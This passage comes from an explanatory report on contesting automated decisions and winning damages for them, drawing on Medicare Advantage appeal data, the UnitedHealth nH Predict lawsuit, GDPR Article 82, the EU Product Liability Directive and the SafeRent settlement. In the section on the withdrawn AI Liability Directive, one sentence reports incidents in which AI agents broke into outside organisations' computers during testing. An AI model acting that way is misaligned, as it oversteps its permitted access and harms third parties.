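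Regulators had already taken some enforcement action. In 2021 the Italian authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had not given its riders the safeguards in Article 22(3). The Dutch fine of €825 million against Uber, which the company has since appealed, suggests that "unenforceable" is too strong. But regulators brought both cases on behalf of many workers, so they are weak evidence of what happens to one rejected borrower who complains alone.

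Platform workers normally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, because directives bind governments. In a country that missed the December deadline, they may have to wait for the national law or use the GDPR instead.

Colorado leaves enforcement of its new rights entirely to the attorney general. If an employer refuses to review a rejection, the applicant cannot sue under the new law, although older laws against discrimination still apply. Before taking action, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed that it would need less than half an additional employee.

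The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise is too vague for businesses to rely on (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It also offers little reassurance to an applicant whose employer overlooks one request by accident, because an unintentional violation falls outside that focus.

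Even this enforcement cannot begin yet. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. Under a court order that month, xAI has until about 17 December, 28 days after the rules are adopted, to ask for an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days afterward, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). If xAI files and the court does not rule until March, the attorney general can never penalize a company for ignoring a request for review in January, even if the law survives.

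## Does contesting a decision work in practice?

A right to contest a decision protects only the people who use it. Some of the best figures on how many people use it come from American health insurance. More than half of people in Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people, now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run with public money. Many expensive treatments need the insurer's approval before they start, which is called prior authorization. The companies must report to the government how many requests they refuse and how many refusals they reverse on appeal.

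Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million, wholly or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those. So patients or their doctors appealed roughly 470,000 refusals and won about 380,000 of those appeals, at least in part. The other 3.6 million refusals stood without an appeal. The figures do not show which refusals involved software.

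Appeals succeed less often elsewhere. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people won 28.7 percent of first appeals in 2022. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), large insurers in 2025 reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans for people with low incomes, and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. KFF calculated the 67 percent differently from the 2024 figure, using percentages that six companies published, so the change does not show that appeals have become harder to win. Those companies did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

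The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for a place in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover from an illness or operation. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

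| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | All refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

People appealed most often for the kind of care where they were least likely to win. They seem to have appealed more often when the care was more expensive. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), traditional Medicare pays an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital, $24,000 for rehabilitation and $16,000 for a nursing facility. Three kinds of care are too few to establish a rule, but they are evidence against assuming that the people who appeal are the ones with good cases.

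### Four in five appeals succeed, but how many refusals are wrong?

The people who appeal are not a random sample of the people refused, so the 80.7 percent can't be treated as the error rate for all refusals. Taken alone, the 2024 figures are consistent with almost any error rate. The rate would be about 9 percent if every successful appeal corrected a mistake and the insurers had made no others, and about 98 percent if everyone who didn't appeal had also been wrongly refused.

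The invented benefits agency, where 4,000 of the 20,000 refusals are wrong, shows how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose 400 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 320 win, while 80 of the 16,000 rightly refused claimants appeal and all lose. The success rate is then 320 out of 480, or 67 percent. If instead 5 percent of each group appeal, with the same chances of winning, there are 160 wins in 1,000 appeals, and the success rate falls to 16 percent even though the program has made the same mistakes.

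A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. By the standard of the invented example, such a refusal still counts as a mistake, but better software would not have prevented it. An insurer may also agree to pay because it wants to protect its plan's public quality rating. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the rating.

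Measuring the error rate requires a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. For a check published in 2022, reviewers at the inspector general's office reread a sample of refusals from one week in June 2019. They found that 13 percent of the refused requests for prior authorization had met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals that people appealed in 2019. The 13 percent is a far better guide to the error rate than the success rate of appeals, though it probably understates how many people were wrongly refused, because it leaves out patients who were entitled to care but whose files didn't yet prove it.

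### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit over automated refusals of care has spread this confusion. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealth, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and other patients or their families are suing the company. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) accepts that the company did not cover Lokken's later care and that others had appealed on his behalf, but denies the accusations about the company's software.

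Those accusations concern nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how much care the patient will need. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth replaced doctors' judgment with this prediction, set staff a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. They also allege that patients could not see the program's reports because the company called them proprietary.

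The complaint's most quoted claim is that UnitedHealth knew the program had a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs infer this from their belief that more than 90 percent of refusals are reversed when patients challenge them, but that figure measures how often challenges succeed, not how often the program is wrong. Their other well-known figure, that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, comes from 2021 data on marketplace plans. In Medicare Advantage, the share was more than fifty times as high in 2024.

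UnitedHealth says the program does not make coverage decisions. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the company's health services business, described it as a guide that helps families and care providers understand what assistance a patient may need.

No court has yet decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He let the other two proceed because they depend on the company's contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

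Patients normally have to complete all four levels of appeal before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the plaintiffs had. The judge let them sue anyway, because two of their allegations, if true, would make the appeals futile. They say that UnitedHealth sent a new refusal whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that got near the last level so that none could reach a court. At this point in a lawsuit a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did either. But a company that behaved this way would have a high success rate for patients on appeal, even though each patient could win several times and still lose the care.

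In March 2026 the same court, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians, and what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth. The *Order* (2026) exempts the source code and the data, and does not settle whether the program decides coverage. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

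That timing cannot separate the program's effect from that of the company that runs it. The court also accepted an unrebutted sworn declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals. But naviHealth refused 68 percent and 73 percent of those requests, respectively, in June 2024, more than insurers' own staff or other contractors did, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Something other than this program must explain those refusals. It might be company policy or the mix of patients, and it could also explain some of the refusals for nursing facilities.

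The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. Under the timetable that magistrate judge Elkins (2026) set in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken lost his cover. Three people who joined the 2024 complaint as named plaintiffs had died by September 2026, and their estates have taken their place.

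### 320 corrections against 1,200

If 10 percent of the invented agency's 4,000 wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 80 percent of those win, the agency corrects 320 refusals. A reviewer who checked every refusal beforehand and caught 30 percent of the wrong ones would correct 1,200. Appeals would match that if 37.5 percent of the wrongly refused claimants appealed. Even the refusals of long-term hospital care, where a stay costs $43,000, were appealed only 36 percent of the time.

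This comparison leaves out the new mistakes reviewers make. At the 2 percent false-override rate used earlier, reviewers who check only the refusals would wrongly approve 320 claims, so they would reduce the total number of errors by 880. Appeals would match that if 27.5 percent of wrongly refused claimants appealed and no undeserving claimant won. If reviewers check all 100,000 claims, they create more wrong refusals than they correct, so even one successful appeal would help claimants more than the review does.

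Appeals also take less staff time. The agency could spend ten hours on each of 480 appeals and still use less than the 5,000 hours it needs to check every refusal. But the claimant has to make the case herself and wait for the answer. For care after a hospital stay, KFF reports that a first refusal delayed treatment by five to six days on average, during which many patients faced daily charges for the hospital bed.

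### Who does not appeal

Some people never learn that they have anything to contest. A rejected job applicant may not know that a program ranked her, or that it used a false employment date. A benefits claimant does get a letter, but it may be in a language she reads badly, or she may assume the computer's figure is right. She may have no free day to collect documents and no money for an adviser. She may also fear that if she contests the decision, the agency will go through the rest of her file. A driver may similarly worry that he will lose future work if he complains.

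Illness makes it harder to contest a decision. A patient refused a place in a nursing facility is often still in hospital and has to arrange other care within days. In earlier KFF research, a quarter of insured adults had difficulty understanding terms their insurer used. That survey covered insured adults in general, and people recovering from a stroke, for example, may have more difficulty.

In 2024, the share of refusals that were appealed ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS. The inspector general also found that insurers refused skilled nursing care to people already living in nursing homes 40 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Nursing home residents are likely to find appeals especially difficult. But the insurers' regular reports contain only totals for each contract, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether poorer, sicker or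 less educated patients appeal less often.

Appeals can widen the gap between groups even while they correct mistakes, if people who struggle with official letters appeal less often. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 2,000 claimants who read such letters easily and 2,000 who struggle with them. If 18 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second appeal, and 80 percent of appeals in each group succeed, the first group gets 288 corrections and the second gets 32. The wrong refusals were evenly split before the appeals, but more of them remain in the second group afterward. A reviewer who checked every refusal would at least have opened the files of both groups.

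Letting others appeal on the person's behalf probably helps. Patients who need a long-term care hospital are among the sickest, yet refusals of this care drew the most appeals, which suggests that relatives, doctors or hospitals often filed them. Hospitals also have the records and staff to appeal, and a financial interest in the outcome. Most benefit claimants and job applicants have no such help unless a union, advice centre or charity provides it.

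Reviewing decisions automatically is more reliable than relying on people to ask. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, it has to send the file to an independent reviewer, so nobody drops out at that point through exhaustion or a missed deadline. The patient still has to start the first appeal. An agency could make that step automatic too, but this would mean reviewing all 20,000 refusals, which is a form of human oversight. A cheaper improvement is a letter that prints the income figure next to a box saying "this is wrong", with a free telephone number for people who can't fill in the form. The Digital Services Act removes some of the same obstacles for people in the EU who lose an account, by requiring platforms to give reasons and providing access to low-cost outside dispute bodies.

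Collective complaints cover people who would never complain alone. If the court lets the nH Predict plaintiffs represent all affected members, those members will not each have to find out about the program and hire a lawyer. But collective complaints take longer, as the timetable shows, and the parties have to argue over whether the members' cases are similar enough to decide together.

### Is an appeal just human oversight again?

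An appeal normally ends with a person reviewing a system's decision. If reviewers defer to machines, work under pressure and overrule correct outputs, there is little reason to expect them to do better on appeal. They may be the same employees. This objection matters in the example because the 320 corrections depend on appeal reviewers recognising 80 percent of the wrong refusals put to them. If they recognised only 30 percent, like the reviewers beforehand, 120 claimants would win, and all 4,000 wrongly refused claimants would have to appeal to match the 1,200 corrections made by the earlier review.

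One reply is that the appellant brings new facts. A reviewer who opens the benefits file before the decision sees the employer's false report and nothing to contradict it. After the appeal, the file also contains the letter that ended the job in February, so the reviewer can compare two documents instead of guessing when the program is wrong. Some insurance refusals fit this account because they resulted from missing paperwork. The reply fails where the claimant has nothing to add. Lena, the rejected loan applicant, can prove to the bank that she repaid part of her debt, but not that the formula gives too much weight to her postcode. Extra information also doesn't guarantee a better decision, as the bail judges showed.

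Errors are also more concentrated among appeals than among all decisions. Only 5 percent of the agency's decisions are wrong, but 400 of the 480 appeals are from people wrongly refused. Even if reviewers caught only 30 percent of those errors and mistakenly granted all 80 undeserving appeals, they would correct 120 errors and create 80. With the same error rates, reviewers checking every decision before it was issued would create far more errors than they corrected. This advantage depends on the assumption that wrongly refused people are much more likely to appeal than rightly refused people. If both groups appeal equally often, only one appeal in five is justified, the same proportion as among all refusals, and a careless reviewer can again do more harm than good.

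The third difference is that someone argues against the decision. A reviewer working through a queue sees only what the system presents, whereas an appellant names the suspected mistake and can object if the answer ignores it. This puts pressure on whoever answers the appeal, especially when an outsider will read the answer. The inspector general has suggested that automatic independent review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at their own refusals, which would help explain why they reverse more of them than Medicaid and marketplace insurers do. The explanation is plausible, but UnitedHealth doesn't fit it. UnitedHealth reversed 81 percent of appealed refusals in its Medicaid plans, which have no such automatic review, while the other Medicaid insurers with usable figures reversed between 22 and 48 percent.

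A high reversal rate does not prove that anyone reviewed the cases carefully. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed refusals for nursing facilities, according to Becker's. An official who grants almost every appeal may be checking as little as a clerk who confirms almost every refusal. Granting most appeals helps the patients who appeal, but a company could still refuse widely, pay for those who object and keep the rest of the money. With the average figures for nursing facilities, 100 refusals would lead to 18 appeals and 17 reversals. At $16,000 a stay, the other 83 refusals would save about $1.3 million, less whatever the insurer spent on other care for those patients. Losing nearly every appeal therefore need not cost an insurer much, though these figures do not show that any insurer planned this.

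The objection is therefore right that an appeal needs a competent person with time and authority, for the same reasons that oversight does, but it is wrong to treat the two tasks as equally difficult. An appeal is much easier to judge than an unmarked file in a queue when it includes a new document, though it may be no easier otherwise.

### What reversals can reveal

An appeal can help people who never made one, if the agency finds out why it lost. Suppose 1,500 of the 4,000 wrong refusals come from one fault in the program, which counts wages from jobs that have already ended. At the usual rates, 150 of these claimants appeal and 120 win. Paying those 120 corrects only their cases. If officials also record the reason for every reversal, they would soon notice the shared fault, and could have the program repaired and search the old refusals for others like them. That would correct another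 1,380 cases. Together with the 320 successful appeals, the total would be 1,700, more than the reviewer's 1,200, without any more people appealing.

Correcting a pattern of wrong decisions through appeals requires someone who can see the appeals together and has a duty to act on them. Australian tribunals ruled against Robodebt debts in individual cases, but the government kept issuing new ones. Medicare Advantage insurers' annual reports combine all services, so a 95 percent reversal rate for nursing facilities could be hidden in an overall rate of about 80 percent. The difference became public only because the inspector general collected the individual requests from June 2024. The data also showed that naviHealth had handled half of the nursing-facility requests, refused a larger share than others did, and had 97 percent of its appealed refusals reversed.

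Faults that mainly affect people who don't appeal lead to few reversals, so counting reversals can miss them. The agency can check for these faults by reopening a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. In the example, 3,600 of those 19,520 refusals are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about 92 wrong ones. That is enough to estimate the error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points and to show whether people who don't appeal have different problems from those who do.

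The inspector general asked the federal agency that runs Medicare to regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor. It also asked the agency to fix the problems in first reviews that lead to so many reversals. The agency did not say whether it agreed with the recommendations on nursing facilities. It is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to require it from all plans in 2027, but KFF thinks the results won't be available for several years.

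## When can a harmed person recover damages?

If the benefits claimant wins her appeal, the agency pays the benefits it owes her. That payment does not compensate her for the flat she lost while waiting or the interest on money she borrowed for rent. To recover those losses, she needs a law that covers her kind of harm, enough evidence to meet its requirements, and a defendant who can pay. The EU's strictest law on faulty software excludes most of the harm automated decisions cause.

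### Software as a defective product

That law is the new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024). EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive covers only products placed on the market or first used after that date. A scoring program that a bank bought in 2024 therefore still falls under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

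The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and so do companies that build software for their own use. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

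Outsiders can rarely prove a defect in software, so the directive makes proof easier. Suppose a hospital program wrongly classes a patient's test results as normal, the doctors send her home, and she has a stroke. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer withholds it, the court presumes that the program was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or obviously malfunctioned. If the harm is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If the case is still too complex for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have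 discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

But the directive compensates only for death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Under its preamble, "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" do not trigger liability by themselves. The patient can claim the salary she lost because of her stroke, but a job applicant who lost the same salary because a program wrongly rejected him can't. Neither can Lena, the rejected loan applicant, claim for the extra interest if she had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

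A few automated decisions may still fall within it. Injury includes medically certified psychological harm, so a claimant who became seriously depressed after a wrongful refusal could try to sue. She would have to persuade the court that a program that miscounts income is unsafe, not just inaccurate. Someone who lost family photographs when faulty software deleted an account might have a better claim, if there was no free backup. Camille Hanson could not claim for lost teaching material because she used her accounts to teach English.

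### Damages under data protection law

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim damages for financial loss and for non-material damage such as distress. They can claim against the organisation that decided how to use their data, including a public agency, and sometimes against a contractor that handled the data for it. They can't claim against a developer that sold the software but never handled the data. The organisation escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

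CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR* lists three conditions that the claimant must prove: a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. A wrong decision is therefore not enough. If a bank clerk with accurate data considered Lena's application properly but judged it badly, the bank may not have broken the GDPR.

Lena's outdated debt record gives her a stronger case, because the GDPR requires accurate data and the mistake made the lender refuse her loan. If she borrowed €10,000 elsewhere at an interest rate four percentage points higher, she lost about €400 in the first year. But she can prove that the mistake caused this loss only because she knows the formula. Most people don't, so their financial claims fail because they can't show that the error caused their loss.

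A German case shows that a claim can succeed without proof of financial loss. A woman applied for small consumer loans and other contracts, and companies turned her down 19 times between December 2022 and October 2023 after receiving scores from a credit agency. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court found that the agency had broken Articles 15 and 22. It awarded her €3,000 for feeling powerless before a system she could not understand, but nothing for financial loss, because a lawful procedure might well have led to the same refusals. It also ordered her to pay three quarters of the legal costs, since most of her other demands had failed. On the usual German fee scales, her share probably came to more than the €3,000 she was awarded.

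The regional court in Bamberg had awarded €1,000 over automated scores a month earlier, though the claimant had to bear 63 percent of the costs (LG Bamberg, 2025). The appeal court there has since taken a narrower view, indicating in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (OLG Bamberg, 2026) that calculating or sending a score is not enough for a claim under Article 22.

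How much distress counts as damage is also in dispute. The CJEU has set no minimum level of seriousness, but it requires proof that the person suffered something. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that when a bank disclosed a job applicant's failed salary negotiations, the court accepted worry and anger as damage if the applicant could prove he had felt them. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the court applied Article 82 to a company that had refused a request for access to data. According to CMS, the court confirmed that losing control over one's data, or not knowing what happens to it, can be damage even if nobody misuses the data.

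German courts have differed on what counts as damage under Article 82 GDPR. The Federal Court of Justice treated mere loss of control as damage after a music service's user data appeared on the darknet, according to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026). A higher regional court refused damages for unwanted advertising because the claimant had shown no concrete negative consequence, according to Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026). A rejected borrower has an advantage over both claimants because a refused loan is a concrete consequence.

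She still has to show that the score led to the refusal. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* explains that this seemed almost impossible for people who could not see how the bank had decided. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice made it easier by ruling that courts must presume the score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a company and the company turned the person down at about the same time. dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) gives the example of a refused loan. The four people in that case wanted information, not money, but a damages claim based on Article 22 raises the same question, so the presumption will probably help there too.

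### Discrimination and the SafeRent settlement

Anti-discrimination law covers purely financial losses and applies even to practices that nobody intended to be discriminatory. In American housing cases, claimants must show that a particular practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The defendant can answer that the practice serves a legitimate purpose, but the claimants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve the same purpose. EU law has a similar concept of indirect discrimination and shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once the facts suggest discrimination.

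Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. She had a publicly funded housing voucher that would pay much of her rent, and references showing that she had always paid on time. The building's managers refused her because a program from the company SafeRent gave her too low a score. They told her that they accepted no appeals and could not override the result.

Louis and other tenants sued SafeRent, arguing that the program relied on credit history and unrelated debts, took no account of the vouchers, and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge let the discrimination claims against it proceed. The court gave final approval to a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, roughly half of it for the tenants' lawyers. For five years it may not score applicants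 with vouchers unless outside experts have validated the score. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the program discriminated.

The change to the scoring may matter more to future tenants than the money did to past ones. But this route is open only to people who can show a disadvantage linked to a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Lena might use it against the postcode rule, but not against the outdated debt record, because a random mistake is not discrimination. In the United States, a presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so claimants can expect less help from the government, but the order does not stop private lawsuits.

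### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for people whom product liability would not cover. It would have kept national rules that require fault, but made fault easier to prove. The Commission's text in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes the directive as laying down common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. A rejected job applicant could have sought evidence about the software, but only if national law compensated that kind of loss.

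The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in its drive to simplify EU law. Parliament argued about this again on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability act, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

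Kokalari's answer does not deal with compensation. The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies, but it gives the people harmed no right to damages. Supporters of a new act are mostly thinking about other harms. Their recent push followed incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during testing. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute described members' concern that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when such experiments go wrong. A law written for that problem could easily fail to cover people refused a loan.

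### Italy's presumption of causation

Italy has gone ahead alone with Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. According to Mondaq, the decree gives people harmed by AI several procedural advantages but does not create strict liability. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the other side to hand over logs, risk assessments and information about human oversight. If a party refuses without good reason to produce documents that the AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the harm derives from a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused it. Certification under the Act does not by itself protect a company.

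Suppose the invented benefits agency were in Italy and had untrained clerks review its refusals, in breach of Article 26 of the AI Act. If a claimant were wrongly refused, the agency, not the claimant, would have the burden of proof. It would have to show that a trained clerk would also have missed the mistake. It might do this by citing research on how often competent reviewers miss errors. If they catch only 30 percent, the agency could argue that the claimant would probably have been refused anyway.

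For now, the presumption will rarely help in cases about jobs, loans or benefits, because the AI Act's duties for those systems have not yet taken effect. It will not help against simple rule-based programs, which the Act does not cover.

### The British consultation

The EU's new product rules do not apply in Great Britain. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is consulting until 14 January 2027 on extending strict liability to software and AI systems. According to its *Product liability* page, the Commission also proposes compensation for psychiatric harm and destroyed data, and expects to publish a final report in late 2027.

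Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes a proposal that differs from the EU's approach. If a defect is exceptionally difficult to prove, the defendant would have to either rebut a presumption that the product was defective or accept the alleged defect. If it accepted, damages would start at 50 percent of the claimant's losses. A patient with losses of £100,000 would then start from £50,000 without a long dispute between experts. But a developer that knew its product was defective could also use this option to halve the damages it owed, unless the court adjusted the figure.

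British product liability law excludes purely financial loss, as Legal 500 notes, and the Law Commission's main proposals would not change that. Other English law offers limited help. A government-backed group of legal experts concluded that contract and negligence law can deal with harm from AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Liability*. But a rejected applicant usually has no contract, and English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss in negligence unless the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the claimant.

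### Why the size of the bill matters

Liability can also prevent harm by making it expensive for those who cause it. Suppose each of the invented agency's 4,000 wrong refusals costs the claimant €1,000, so the total harm is €4 million a year. For €1 million, the agency could correct its data and halve the number of wrong refusals. The correction would prevent €2 million of harm, so it is worth making.

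The agency itself may lose money by making the correction. If only 5 percent of the victims recover their losses, the agency pays 200 people a total of €200,000. Halving the errors would save it €100,000, a tenth of what the correction costs.

| Share of victims who recover | Agency pays now | Agency pays after the correction | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €200,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| 25% | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
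| 50% | €2,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| 100% | €4,000,000 | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |

An agency that cared only about money would not fix the errors until half the victims recovered damages. The real threshold is probably lower because the agency also faces legal fees, bad publicity and fines, although courts often award less than people lost, which would raise it.

### Collective actions and multiplied damages

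A single lawsuit that covers many victims, like the class action planned on behalf of Uber drivers, can raise the share. If a consumer association sued for all 4,000 claimants and won, the agency would owe the full €4 million. EU countries must allow approved organisations to bring such actions, including claims under the GDPR and the new product rules. National law decides whether people have to sign up or are included unless they opt out. If they have to sign up, the problem partly remains, because people who don't know that a program wronged them will not join. In the Netherlands, people can be included automatically.

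Britain is more cautious. In 2021 its Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, because each user would have had to prove damage. The Law Commission is reviewing a possible class action regime for consumers, but Mondaq's *The Law Commission of England Wales announces a review* predicts that any change will be years away.

The other answer is to multiply the damages. If one victim in 20 recovers, a court could award each successful claimant 20 times their loss. The agency would pay 200 people €20,000 each, or €4 million, and would again have reason to correct its data. Economists have long defended punitive damages for this reason. But those 200 people receive a windfall while the other 3,800 get nothing, and the court can set the right multiplier only if it knows what share of victims recover. If it kept the multiplier at 20 and publicity raised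 the share to 50 percent, the agency would pay €40 million for €4 million of harm.

Article 82 of the GDPR does not allow punitive damages, because its purpose is to compensate, not to punish. Heise online reports that even the seriousness of the company's fault may not affect the amount of compensation. American law allows punitive damages, although the Supreme Court has said they should seldom be ten or more times the actual harm.

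An American lawsuit combined both methods. The credit agency TransUnion compared its customers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, using only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report contained a false match. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. In 2017 a jury awarded each of them about $984 in statutory damages and $6,353 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only 1,853 of them could recover damages, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any business during the period at issue.

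Collective actions have other risks. A company may pay to settle a weak claim because it can't afford to lose, and the claimants' lawyers may settle a strong one for too little because a settlement guarantees their fees. In the SafeRent case, a court had to approve the terms, which gives some protection against both risks.

### What keeps people from suing

Most people with a claim for €1,000 would be unwise to bring it alone. If a claimant has an even chance of winning and would owe €2,500 in costs if she lost, she would lose €750 on average by suing. Small-claims courts and legal aid reduce the cost, but they seldom pay for an expert to examine a program.

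Courts are also slow. A man sued over a wrongful entry in SCHUFA's records, and a court in Mainz first decided his case in November 2021. In May 2025, the Federal Court of Justice sent his damages claim back for another hearing (Bundesgerichtshof, *Datenschutzgrundverordnung*, 2025). A person who needs the money for rent cannot wait that long and may settle even a good claim for little.

A small developer can go bankrupt when the first large claim succeeds, sometimes leaving nobody to pay damages. The Product Liability Directive permits countries to set up compensation schemes for this situation but does not require it.

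Suing a government can be even harder. American states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court unless they consent or Congress has validly removed the immunity. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), Illinois had processed applications for disability and old-age benefits too slowly. The Supreme Court held that a federal court could make the state's officials follow the rules in future, but could not make the state pay the benefits people had missed. In the EU, people can claim under Article 82 from public agencies as well as companies, so it is one of the few routes the benefits claimant could use.

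American companies can also keep customers and employees out of court through contracts that require each person to bring claims alone in private arbitration. The Supreme Court upheld such terms for consumers in 2011 and for employees in 2018. When individual claims are small, these clauses can remove nearly all the financial pressure on a company. They don't bind a job applicant who signed nothing, and EU consumer law often makes them unenforceable. For the claims it covers, the EU's Product Liability Directive forbids any contract term that limits a company's liability toward an injured person.

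Insurance is supposed to ensure that victims can be compensated. One reason the Law Commission gives for strict liability is that manufacturers can insure themselves and spread the cost across their customers, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). That reason is weaker if insurers will not cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can use to exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies, and some have written broader exclusions. Italy's decree lets victims sue the insurer directly, but only within the limits of the policy. An uninsured company has more reason to be careful because it pays for every mistake itself, but only as long as it has assets to lose.

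### Does liability change what companies do?

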